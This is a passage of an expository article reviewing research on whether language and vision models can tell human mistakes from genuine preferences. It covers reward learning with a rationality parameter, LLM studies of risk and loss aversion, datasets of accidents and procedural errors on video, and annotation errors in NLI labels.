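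They think the results of both experiments come from models expecting people to choose rationally. Human observers expect the same, which would explain why models agree with them about what someone wants, and this expectation would also explain why models are wrong about what people will actually choose. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people predicting others' gambles expect them to be less swayed by risk than they really are. If they are right, adding more outside raters would not reveal a judge model's mistakes, because the raters would share them.

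However, the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in their gambling problems, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o expected more rationality than a human observer would have. Choosing candy is also much easier than comparing gambles because it requires no arithmetic, and assuming that people take the candy they like may be quite accurate. The experiment had no record of what the choosers actually liked, so a correlation of 0.97 doesn't show whether the observers were right.

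Ranking choices by how strongly they suggest a preference also reveals little about how rational an observer thinks people are. Taking the black candy over four others is better evidence of liking black than taking the only bag on offer, whether people choose by mistake once in a hundred times or once in three. Two observers who disagree about how often people make mistakes can therefore rank these choices the same way but differ greatly in how sure they are that the person likes black.

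### How a slip becomes a preference

Suppose an observer sees someone choose machine B, the safer one. With made-up numbers, the observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that this person has a taste for safety, which would make her choose B 95% of the time. Otherwise she wants the most money on average and chooses B only by a slip. If s is the probability of a slip, Bayes' rule gives:

P(taste for safety given B) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × s).

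If slips occur 1% of the time, the probability that someone who chose B has a taste for safety is 0.19/0.198, or about 96%. If they occur 30% of the time, it is 0.19/0.43, or about 44%. An observer who thinks people almost never slip will therefore be nearly certain that someone who chose B has a taste for safety, even if the true rate is 30% and more than half of the people who chose B slipped.

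The same disagreement can be expressed as a difference in the rationality parameter β. If the reward gap for someone without the taste is the $3.55 difference in expected value, a 1% slip rate corresponds to a β of about 1.3, and a 30% slip rate to a β of about 0.24. A higher β implies fewer slips, so an observer who overestimates it will interpret mistakes as preferences.

How much an observer learns from watching her choose again depends on what causes her slips as well as how common they are. If slips are independent and occur 30% of the time, a second safe choice on a similar problem raises the probability that she prefers safety from 44% to about 71%. But someone who misunderstands the odds once is likely to misunderstand them again. If 30% of people without that preference choose the safe option every time for this reason, the probability after two safe choices is only about 43%.

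A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed inferring people's goals by inverting a language model. GPT-4o rarely predicts that people will take the gamble with the lower average payoff, so an observer who inverted it would tend to look for an unusual preference when someone did. Liu and colleagues did not try this, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

### The cost of overestimating β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues measured how much worse a system learns rewards when its β is wrong. They simulated people in small grid worlds where the color of each square determined its reward. A simulated person could demonstrate a good route, say which of two routes was better, or stop a robot partway along its route. The learner had to infer which of 1,000 possible reward functions the person had.

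The researchers compared three learners. One assumed that β was 1, another estimated β from earlier feedback, and the third knew the true value. They scored each learner by its regret, which here means the true reward it lost through wrong inferences. When people were much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the learner that assumed this value did badly, while the one that estimated β did about as well as the one that knew it. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

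Suppose a person picks an option that is worth 1 less to her than the best one available. Under her true reward function, a learner that assumes a rationality of β̂ gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β̂), which is 37% at β̂ = 1 and 0.7% at β̂ = 5. A false reward function under which her mistake was the best choice can give it a probability close to 1. As β̂ grows, the learner becomes more confident in the false reward function, and a single mistake can lead it to nearly rule out the true one.

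Underestimating β makes the learner more cautious, so it needs more evidence to settle on a reward function. If the person never makes mistakes, the learner still favors the right reward, but less strongly. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low estimate when nobody can estimate β accurately. The estimate should stay above zero, though, because a learner that sets β to zero treats every choice as random and learns nothing.

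They also tested simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β reduced regret when these people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they misjudged the chances of good outcomes. Even where it helped, this learner often did much worse than one given the exact bias. This fits Chan and colleagues' results. A lower β can reduce the weight the learner gives to a biased person's choices, but it doesn't indicate the direction of the bias.

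In one study, seven real users gave demonstrations through controls that sometimes slipped, and also compared pairs of routes. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. The same person can therefore need a different β for each kind of feedback, though seven users are too few to show how much these values vary.

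To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave each user known goals and observed how well the user pursued them. They acknowledge that this is hard outside a laboratory, because it assumes that an experimenter can get someone to adopt a chosen goal. When the goal is unknown, as it usually is, estimating β again requires a normative assumption about what counts as an error.

### Learning preferences set in advance

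Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown preferences by simulating people and setting their preferences in advance. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) created simulated customers with fixed attitudes to risk and asked GPT-5, Gemini and Claude to learn these attitudes from the customers' choices. They could then check the models' answers against the customers' true attitudes.

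Each customer divides a budget of 100 between two assets. One pays out if event A happens and the other if event B happens, and the two events are equally likely. Putting everything into the cheaper asset gives the highest expected return but leaves the customer with nothing if the other event happens. The customer values a division of the budget as:

U = w × u(larger payoff) + (1 − w) × u(smaller payoff), where w = 1/(2 + δ).

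The function u contains the customer's *risk aversion*, which sets how quickly extra money loses value to her. The parameter δ is her *disappointment aversion* (Kim and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter). At δ = 0, she gives both payoffs equal weight, as standard expected utility theory requires. At δ = 0.9, she gives the larger payoff a weight of 0.34, and so gives the smaller one more weight than its probability warrants. If δ is negative, she gives the larger payoff more weight.

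Kim and colleagues gave the models up to 125 of a customer's past choices, but not the formula or the parameters. They then measured how far the models' recommended divisions for 25 new problems were from what the customer would have chosen. For a fairly typical customer, with δ = 0.1, GPT-5's recommendations were on average within 5% of the best ones after only five past choices, and did not improve further with 125.

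GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. As it saw more of the typical customer's choices, the risk aversion implied by its recommendations moved toward the true value, but the implied disappointment aversion (δ) stayed near zero. That error was only 0.1, but GPT-5's estimate of δ also failed to improve for most other customers, apart from some progress at δ = 0.9. Gemini did best with customers who were strongly averse to disappointment. Claude learned both parameters across most of the range.

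Three standard machine-learning methods, trained on the same data, kept improving as the number of choices grew and largely recovered both parameters. The choices therefore contained enough information to do better than GPT-5 did, so its difficulty with disappointment aversion comes from the model and not the task.

When GPT-5 saw no past choices, it recommended whatever gave the highest expected return, the same rule that the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment predicted people would follow. After a single example, it sometimes copied the pattern so literally that it put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset, which no sensible customer would want when both events are equally likely. With long histories from some disappointment-averse customers, it tended to split the assets about evenly even when the customer's own choices varied with the prices.

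Good performance on this test would not show that a model can tell mistakes from preferences. The simulated customers always make the best choice for their own preferences, so their histories contain no mistakes. Kim and colleagues also classify disappointment aversion as a preference by including it in the formula for what the customer values. Someone else could call it a bias, arguing that people should weigh equally likely outcomes equally. A model could recover δ perfectly and still have no basis for deciding whether to respect a real customer's fear of disappointment or help her overcome it.

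## Choices that reveal no preference, and biases named as biases

Someone who takes two US dollars instead of one yen hasn't shown that she likes dollars. Two dollars are worth far more, so she would make the same choice if she had no favorite currency. An observer who infers preferences from choices has to recognize cases like this and infer no preference from them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B could do so, using two invented currencies.

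### Tenits and Tanas

In the first study, the prompt told the models that Tenits and Tanas are currencies of the same country and exchange one for one, but that "people tend to treat them differently". It then gave four examples, such as people preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 407 Tenits to 413 Tanas. The second study swapped the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas. Tanas were the preferred currency in half of the sessions, so a liking for one of the names could not explain the results.

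Let v be the value of one Tana to these people, measured in Tenits. If they prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, then 11 is greater than 12v, so v is less than 11/12, or about 0.917. They are giving up money to get Tenits, which is a real preference. In the second study, the example that limits v most is the choice of 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, which shows only that v is less than 413/407, or about 1.015. People who value the currencies equally, or even like Tanas 1% more, would make that choice.

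The models then said whether they themselves would prefer a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, or a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies. Each study had 400 separate sessions, 100 for each combination of model and chosen currency.

In both studies, the models were more willing to take the sure amount when it came in the currency that people had chosen. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations in the second study. For the first, the paper gives 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. By either figure, choices that revealed no preference influenced the models about as much as choices that revealed one. In the first study, the models followed people's preference in 37.5% of sessions when doing so gave up no expected value, and in 17% when it gave up half the lottery's expected value. The effect also shrank in the second study as the models had to give up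 more.

In every session of the second study, GPT-4o concluded in its written answers that people preferred the currency they chose. The models in Liu and colleagues' gambling experiment predicted that people would choose rationally, and an observer who expects rational choices should have noticed that people were simply taking the larger amount.

Yechiam and Tarabeih consider GPT-4o's conclusion illogical, and it would be if the prompt had listed only the choices. But the prompt also includes a statement that people treat the currencies differently. If this means that people value them differently, v cannot be exactly 1, so either people prefer Tenits or v falls in the narrow gap between 1 and 1.015. Because that gap is so narrow, a careful reader would bet on Tenits too. To test whether the models can recognize an uninformative choice, an experimenter would have to remove the statement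 about different treatment.

GPT-4o may well be able to recognize a choice that reveals no preference, because its answers closely matched people's in Liu and colleagues' candy experiment. But in that experiment it had to judge how strong the evidence was. With the currency prompt it had to say what it would choose, so it had less reason to examine what the examples proved.

### Reading about loss aversion

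The other two studies concern *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The number λ (lambda) measures how much more. For someone with a λ of 2, losing $5 counts as much as winning $10, so she refuses a coin toss that would win her $6 or cost her $5. Someone with a λ of 1 accepts it.

In the third study, which had 800 sessions, the models read about a made-up experiment in which people accepted or refused six coin tosses. Each toss could win them $6 or cost them between $2 and $7. In one version of the experiment, 75% of people refused to risk $6 to win $6, while in the other, 65% accepted. The models then decided whether they would accept the same six tosses.

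Both models became more like the people they had read about. GPT-4o's average λ was 1.26 after the loss-averse version and 1.07 after the other, and Qwen's was 1.74 and 0.94. In those sessions the experiment had 10,583 participants. Cutting the number to 43 made almost no difference, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying. They are partly right, because if 60% of 43 people refuse a toss, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points and the true split could be even. But if 75% refuse, the margin is about 13 points, and a careful reader would still conclude that most people refuse that toss.

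The prompts in the third study did not call anyone's behavior a bias. In the fourth, the models read the title and abstract of a published meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and then decided on nine coin tosses. According to Yechiam and Tarabeih, the meta-analyses explicitly describe loss aversion as a bias. Brown and colleagues (2024) estimated an average λ of 1.96 in people, Walasek and colleagues (2024) estimated 1.31, and Yechiam's own meta-analysis with Zeif (2025) estimated 1.07.

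In another 800 sessions, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 when it read nothing, 1.79 after it read Brown and colleagues' abstract, and 1.04 after it read Yechiam and Zeif's. The 1.79 is most of the way to the human figure. Qwen's λ changed much less and was 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. In 400 more sessions, GPT-4o read the full papers, and its λ was 1.52 after the first and 1.08 after the second. Scientific reports of a bias can therefore make a model more biased, which Yechiam and Tarabeih compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

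However, the researchers prompted the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". A model that obeys has little to base its answer on except how people behave, so the experiment partly measures obedience. The researchers also did not test a version of the abstracts that left out the description of loss aversion as a bias. The models copied people despite this description, but we can't tell whether they would have copied them more without it.

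The copying also depended on how the researchers asked. When GPT-4o decided on all six tosses from the third study at once instead of one at a time, what it had read about people changed its answers only where the possible loss equaled the possible gain, so refusing cost nothing on average.

The models made their own choices in all four studies, and a model could copy loss aversion while labeling it a mistake in someone else. Only GPT-4o's written comments on the currencies are judgments about people. Asking a model directly whether a loss-averse person is making a mistake would be a better test, but scoring the replies would require a correct answer, and economists disagree about what that is.

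### Why economists disagree about loss aversion

Those who call loss aversion a mistake point out that $5 buys the same things whether someone has just won it or is about to lose it. A person who refuses a coin flip that would win her $6 or lose her $5 gives up 50 cents on average. The stakes are too small to affect how she lives, so it is hard to see what she gets in return.

They can also point to an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky (1979), the psychologists whose prospect theory made loss aversion famous. One group of participants imagined receiving $1,000 and then chose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. Most took the $500. Another group imagined receiving $2,000 and then chose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most took the toss. But both groups were offered the same final amounts, either $1,500 for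 certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. They chose differently because they started from different amounts. Loss aversion also depends on a starting point, because losses are measured from one.

But someone may refuse the toss because losing $5 would bother her twice as much as winning $5 would please her, in which case refusing serves her own aim. Economists who remove loss aversion from her choices to find out what she really wants assume that she is, as *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes it, a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

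Whether losses hurt more than equal gains please is partly a question of fact, and the evidence is mixed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* notes that loss aversion is weaker in people's reported feelings than in their choices. In the experiment it adapted for language models, people rated their feelings about gains and losses as about equally strong. Someone who refuses a bet because she overestimates how bad losing will feel is making a mistake by her own standard.

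Language models would be a poor guide to these feelings. Eight of nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses when they rated each outcome separately. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and rated large losses about half as intense. The models were rating how the outcome would feel to them, though, so they might answer differently about a particular person.

Researchers also dispute how common loss aversion is. Yechiam and Zeif's λ of 1.07 comes from Brown and colleagues' own data, but only from lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and in no particular order. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) describes researcher David Gal's doubts about experiments in which people are reluctant to sell a mug. His own participants seemed mostly indifferent to their mugs, and he began to suspect that they kept them out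 of inertia. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues found in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that people's attitudes to gains and losses vary widely, and that not everyone is loss averse. An observer who assumed a λ of 2 for everybody would misread many people.

In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2023) say it is unresolved whether reference-dependent behavior is a bias or a genuine preference. They treat the answer as a normative judgment for the analyst to make, and work out what follows from each answer. Their example is retirement in Germany, where more workers retire at exactly the official "normal" age than financial incentives can explain. In the simplest version of their model, workers treat leisure given up after that age as a loss.

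If loss aversion is a bias, workers retire too early for their own good, and a large bonus for working longer would help them. If it is a preference, they have good reason to stop, and too large a bonus would push them into a worse choice. Raising the normal retirement age helps workers in either case. Biased workers would retire closer to the age that is best for them, and workers who really do mind the loss would feel a smaller loss. An adviser therefore needs to know whether loss aversion is a mistake before setting the bonus, but not before deciding whether to raise the age. The conclusion about the age depends on the simple model. If workers also feel lost income as a loss, raising the age could eventually do harm.

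### Separating preferences from beliefs

Someone may turn down a bet because of her beliefs rather than her values. A person with a λ of 2 refuses a fair coin flip to win $110 or lose $100. So does a person who weighs gains and losses equally but thinks she has a 53% chance of losing, since she would lose money on average if that chance were anything above 52.4%. The second person's belief about the coin is false, and almost everyone would call her refusal a mistake.

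Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models' preferences and beliefs separately. They gave 16 classic psychology questions to 12 GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models released between 2022 and 2024, and generally collected 100 answers per question. Six questions were about preferences. One of these was the $110 bet, and another was whether the model would drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, or on a $125 one. The other ten were about beliefs, such as the chance of tails after a coin has just landed heads.

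The researchers called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory and the rules of probability, and human-like if it departed from them in the way most people do. The largest advanced model in each family gave the following results:

| | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
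| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These four models were 23 percentage points less likely than older models to answer preference questions rationally and 41 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted the $110 bet every time, while Claude 3 Opus turned it down in 66% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%.

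Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. They did not test either explanation, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

The two kinds of question have different sorts of answer key. The chance of tails is 50% whatever anyone wants, so a model that gives another figure is wrong. The key for the preference questions rests on the assumption that people ought to follow expected utility theory, which economists dispute in the case of loss aversion. A model that reasons correctly about probability but shares common human attitudes to loss may not be making any mistakes. Inconsistent answers to the calculator question are harder to excuse, because the same drive saves the same $5 in both cases.

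Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. For three of these questions, including the $110 bet, they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and the instruction to "avoid making the mistakes described in prospect theory". This addition lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points compared with the rational-investor instruction alone.

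This is a stricter test than Yechiam and Tarabeih's test with abstracts, because the prompt both called the behavior a mistake and told the models not to repeat it. Bini and colleagues attribute the result to information overload. But a detailed guide to calculating expected utility also made the prompt much longer and had no statistically clear effect, so length alone is a less likely explanation. This fits the idea that models copy the behavior they read about.

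The trend toward more human-like preferences does not seem to have continued. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found λ values between 0.88 and 1.59 in their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found values of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. The trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorize AI agents to trade for them. An agent that gives losses and gains equal weight will make bets that a loss-averse customer would refuse. Whether it is correcting her mistake or ignoring her preference depends on whether loss aversion is a mistake, which economists have not settled.

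## Accidents and deliberate acts on video

Physical accidents should be among the easiest mistakes for a model to recognize. Economists disagree about whether refusing a small bet is a mistake, but almost anyone who saw a person try to jump off a raft and trip into the sea would call the trip an accident. With video, though, the model has to find the relevant moment itself, which it doesn't have to do when a written prompt describes a chess move.

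### Marking the moment an action fails

For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019), Epstein, Chen and Vondrick collected 20,338 clips from YouTube channels that compile "fail" videos. The clips last 3 to 30 seconds, with a median of 7.6, and total more than 50 hours. Earlier action video datasets mostly showed people succeeding at what they were doing, so models trained on them had few examples of failure.

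Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk watched each of many clips and marked the moment when the person's actions start to become unintentional. They also said whether the clip contained any unintentional action, and the researchers removed clips in which most workers saw none. There were 7,368 labeled clips for training and 6,739 for testing. A fourth worker then marked each test clip to show how closely people agree.

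The dataset has three tasks. In classification, a model labels the action in one second of video as intentional, unintentional or changing from one to the other. In localization, it must find the moment of change in a whole clip. In anticipation, it predicts the label 1.5 seconds ahead.

The localization results show how people and the models of 2019 compared:

| | Within 1 second of a worker's mark | Within 0.25 seconds |
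|---|---|---|
| Fourth worker | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Best model | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| Always guessing the middle of the clip | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Guessing at random | 25.9% | 6.8% |

The best model had first learned to recognize actions from more than 600,000 labeled videos. Its score looks less impressive given that always guessing the middle of the clip gets 53.1%, but it still closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the fourth worker's score. It did worse on the other tasks. It classified 64% of the one-second windows correctly, where chance is 33%, and a version trained for anticipation got 60%, where chance is 50%.

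The human figure of 88% measures agreement about when a failure began, not whether one occurred. Every clip came from a fail compilation, and the researchers had removed those in which most workers saw no accident. The figure therefore doesn't show how well people could tell a real fall from one staged for the camera. The workers were outside raters, and nobody asked the people in the clips what they had meant to do, although other researchers have asked this of people who label text.

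People can also fail while acting intentionally. One clip shows two children playing a competitive game that one of them has to lose. The loser doesn't get what she wants, but she may have meant every move, and she can lose to a better player without a slip, a false belief or bad reasoning.

### What the person was trying to do

A timestamp doesn't show what the person was trying to do. *Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) describes a clip in which a man swings a bat at a ball and lands on his face. A model trained on ordinary action labels classifies this as a "faceplant", although he wanted to hit the ball. An observer who inferred his preferences from that label would wrongly conclude that he wanted to fall.

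Mechanical Turk workers had already watched clips from the dataset and answered "what was the goal?" and "what went wrong?". Chakravarthy and colleagues sorted the answers into 44 goals and 30 kinds of mishap, and kept about 2,100 clips. They then trained a system to identify the goals and mishaps. Its mean average precision, which is 100% when a system ranks every correct label above every wrong one, was 52.6% for goals and 41.1% for mishaps. Random guessing would score about 3% on each.

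A human evaluator checked every clip in this smaller collection and could discard it if the person's goal was ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the hardest cases.

*Black Swan* (2024) uses 1,655 of the original test clips to study how well models explain surprising events. In one task, the model sees the beginning and end of a clip and chooses one of three explanations of what happened in between. GPT-4o chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a human expert. In another, the model sees the whole clip and judges whether a proposed explanation of the event is right. GPT-4o was correct 60.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the expert. The expert answered only 150 questions of each kind, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

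The answers to these questions depend on what happened, not on anyone's intentions. But a model has to recognize that a person fell before it can judge whether the fall was deliberate. The models tested date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can recognize in video.

### Questions about intent in 2026

A more recent benchmark includes direct questions about goals. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, selected short clips of real scenes from about 3.8 million online videos and compiled 8,000 questions about the clips. Vision-language models are language models that also accept images or video. One such model drafted the questions, and other models and trained annotators checked them.

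The questions fall into six categories. In "Action & Intent", a model has to infer what someone is trying to do as well as how people and objects move. The others cover skills such as tracking hidden objects, predicting motion and describing a scene from another person's position.

Of the 27 models, Gemini-2.5-pro did best on the intent questions, with 69.5%. Gemini-2.5-flash got 65.0% and GPT-5 got 64.7%. Eleven people answered all 8,000 questions in the benchmark and averaged 90.6%, with individual scores from 84.8% to 95.1%. Gemini-2.5-pro got 57.3% on the whole benchmark. Gu and colleagues don't report human scores for the intent questions alone. If people were as accurate on those questions as they were overall, they would lead Gemini-2.5-pro by about 21 points, but they may have found them easier or harder than the rest.

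The researchers used Gemini-2.5-pro to check whether the questions had clear answers, which may have favored questions it could answer and so raised its score. All three leading models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Models made many of the errors even though they could recognize what was in the video. The researchers paired 200 of the questions with easier ones about something visible in the same frames, such as whether a particular object was present. Six of the seven models tested this way got between 70.5% and 86.0% of the easier questions right, but scored at least 32 percentage points lower on the originals. The seventh, a very small model, did about equally badly on both.

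Two raters, who did not know which model had given which answer, sorted 300 wrong answers from three models by cause. A third rater settled disagreements. About 29% of the errors came from losing track of where or when something happened, and 24% from adopting the wrong point of view. Connecting an action to the wrong goal accounted for 7%, less than the 10% that the raters blamed on ambiguous questions. But the 300 errors came from all six question categories, so the share of wrong goals among errors on intent questions could be much higher. The researchers don't report that share.

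They also tested whether examples about intent teach a model to read intent. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, on 1,409 examples each. Some copies got examples about intent, others got examples about physical motion, and others got a random mixture:

| Training examples | Change on intent questions | Change on motion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | +7.3 points | +1.4 points |
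| Motion | +4.3 points | +6.0 points |
| Random mixture | +2.0 points | +4.1 points |

Before this training, the model scored 50.2% on intent and 37.7% on motion. Intent examples helped more with intent than with motion, and motion examples did the opposite. The combined difference was 7.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Whether intent examples teach intent better than motion examples do is less clear. They led by 3 points on the intent questions, but the researchers trained only two copies of the model on intent examples, and the standard deviation between those two was 3.4 points.

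Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show whether a model can tell human mistakes from preferences. The intent questions ask which goal a visible action serves, not whether the action was an accident. Gu and colleagues also told annotators to reject clips with ambiguous intentions and questions that required speculation about private mental states. This was sensible, since nobody could have checked the answers, but it means the benchmark tests whether models recognize fairly obvious purposes.

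A much smaller test included people who were hiding their intentions. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, showed four models 30 photographs and asked what the people in them intended or felt. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 30 and GPT-4o-mini scored 27.5. But none of the four recognized that someone was cheating in an exam, and they described the person as "focused" or "multitasking". Cheaters try to look as if they are concentrating, and this pretense may have fooled the models. However, the photographs came from stock-image sites, where the people are often posing. With so few images and such old models, the result only hints at where current models might have trouble.

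### Visible signs of an accident

People who fall move in ways that people in control usually don't. Epstein and colleagues used one such difference, speed, to train a network without labels for accidents. They played videos at four frame rates and trained the network to tell which rate they had used. To do this, it had to learn how fast people normally walk, sit and jump. Someone who drops into a chair all at once, instead of lowering herself slowly, may have fallen rather than sat down on purpose.

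After a little more training on labeled clips, this network located the start of the failure to within a second 65.3% of the time. A system that measured only the amount of movement did so 50.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing the middle of the clip. A lot of movement is therefore a poor sign of an accident, since a skilled gymnast also moves a lot. A better sign is movement that is too fast for what the person seems to be doing.

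Other signs of an accident include a person throwing out their arms as they lose their balance, a startled flinch, and a plate breaking on the floor. Most of these signs appear once the accident is under way, so a failure is easier to recognize than to predict. A rater who has seen the whole clip can also use the ending to decide when the accident began.

The same cues can mislead raters. Epstein and colleagues cite *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, a 2016 study by Caruso, Burns and Converse. Slowing a video down changes what observers believe the person intended, even though the actual intention is the same. A model trained on the judgments of raters who watched slowed clips could learn the same error.

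The 2019 models had more trouble when the cause of an accident was hard to see. The researchers sorted 270 clips by cause and found that the models did worst with environmental causes, such as ice, and sudden interventions, such as a bird swooping in. They also did poorly when the person couldn't see something or didn't know something. For example, someone who doesn't know that fire is hot may reach for it smoothly and confidently until she is burned, and her false belief isn't visible in the video.

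### Departures from written instructions

A person may make a mistake, such as putting the wrong ingredient in a bowl, without flinching, falling or breaking anything. To recognize such a mistake, an observer has to know what the person was supposed to do. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey of AI assistants for practical tasks, explains that a step can look plausible by itself and still be wrong because it comes at the wrong time. Loginova and Keller (2026) add in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* that in head-mounted camera videos, the person's hands often hide part of the mistake, and the only sign may be a subtle change in an object.

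*EgoOops* (Haneji, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 50 videos of people following written instructions. Four graduate students wore head-mounted cameras while they built electrical circuits, stacked toy blocks, made cardboard boxes and did two kinds of chemistry experiment. In one video, a student sticks cardboard together with tape. A viewer would notice the mistake only by reading the instructions, which call for glue.

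The researchers define a mistake as a deviation from the instructions, so the written text determines what counts as one. Two annotators who applied this definition to a sample of the videos agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87. Of the 538 segments in the full dataset, 88 contain a mistake and 7 show someone correcting one.

The researchers' own detector performed much better with the text instructions. When the researchers gave it the start and end of each step, its mean average precision was 34.7% with the instructions and 4.7% without them. When it had to locate the steps itself, the figures fell to 2.5% and 0.3%. So to identify mistakes, the detector needed both the instructions and information about which one the student was following at the time.

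The researchers then gave two open vision-language models the instructions and the video of each step, with no further training. Of the segments Qwen2-VL-7B labeled as mistakes, 75.0% were mistakes, but it found only 30.7% of all the actual mistakes. For InternVL2.5-8B, the figures were 47.6% and 34.1%. Of the seven corrections, Qwen found one and InternVL found none.

Qwen's percentages imply that it flagged 36 segments, 27 of them correctly, and missed 61 mistakes. It therefore agreed with the answer key on 87% of segments, compared with 84% for a model that never flagged anything. Qwen's kappa is about 0.38, well below the 0.87 between the two annotators, who had to choose among more categories. These are small models from 2024, and larger current ones might do much better with the same prompt.

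### Mistakes made on purpose

In half of the recordings by Haneji and colleagues, the students made mistakes deliberately. In the other half, they tried to follow the instructions but still made some careless errors. The answer key counts both as mistakes. But when a student who was supposed to get something wrong used tape, she did what she intended, so the tape was not a mistake given her aim.

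The most common error label, with 24 cases, is for picking up the wrong object, noticing and putting it back. In the deliberate recordings, a student would have had to act out both the error and the moment of noticing it. A model trained on such scenes could learn how people act when they pretend to make a mistake, which may differ from how they act when they really make one.

Outside a laboratory, people depart from instructions for their own reasons. Someone might use tape because she has run out of glue, because she thinks tape will hold better or because she misread the page. Only the misreading is clearly a mistake, but all three would get the same label. Using the instructions to identify mistakes adds a normative assumption that the person wants to follow them. That assumption is reasonable for a worker wiring a circuit, but much less so for a cook who has made the dish fifty times.

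Loginova and Keller try to separate mistakes from harmless variations. Under their scoring rules, a departure from the procedure counts as an error if, left uncorrected, it would plausibly change the intended outcome, spoil a later step or leave something in the wrong state along the way. Stirring with a fork instead of a spoon usually wouldn't count. But the intended outcome is the one the procedure is meant to produce, so if someone following a recipe for sweet tea leaves out the sugar because she dislikes it, an annotator who knew only the recipe would have to call that an error.

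Another cooking dataset, EgoPER, labels different kinds of departure separately. According to *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026), it has 4,741 labeled segments, including 215 modifications, 143 slips and 104 additions. Separating slips from modifications comes closer to separating accidents from choices, but a cook can modify a step on purpose or because she misremembers it. The dataset's official training videos contain no errors, so a detector trained on them learns the usual way of cooking but has no examples to show how bad departures differ from good ones.

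A cook could often say whether she had made an error by accident or on purpose, and Peddi, Arya and colleagues (2023) came close to asking in *CaptainCook4D*. Eight people cooked 24 recipes in real kitchens, sometimes following the recipe and sometimes introducing scripted or improvised errors. Afterwards they labeled their own errors, and a second person reviewed the labels. One participant making cucumber raita, a yogurt dish, made three errors on purpose and a fourth by accident, forgetting to peel the cucumber.

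An observer would need that distinction to infer what the cook wanted, but the seven categories in which participants recorded their errors, such as measurement, timing and missing steps, don't include it. Peddi and colleagues call every departure an error, whether or not the cook intended it, so a detector trained to separate errors from normal steps learns to treat the forgotten peeling and the three planned errors alike.

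## Labels that annotators later withdrew

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' own later judgments to decide which labels were mistakes. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote down their reasons. At least a month later, they read all the reasons, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by their reason for it.

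The task is natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis, assumes the premise is true, and decides whether the hypothesis is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). People often disagree, sometimes because a sentence can reasonably be read in two ways. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) calls this kind of disagreement *human label variation* and argues that it is an opportunity rather than a problem. But annotators also make errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. The dataset's name, VariErr, stands for variation versus error.

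### The two rounds

Weber-Genzel and colleagues took their 500 pairs from ChaosNLI, an earlier collection in which 100 crowd workers had labeled each pair. ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed, so VariErr has far more disagreement than an ordinary dataset. VariErr's four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

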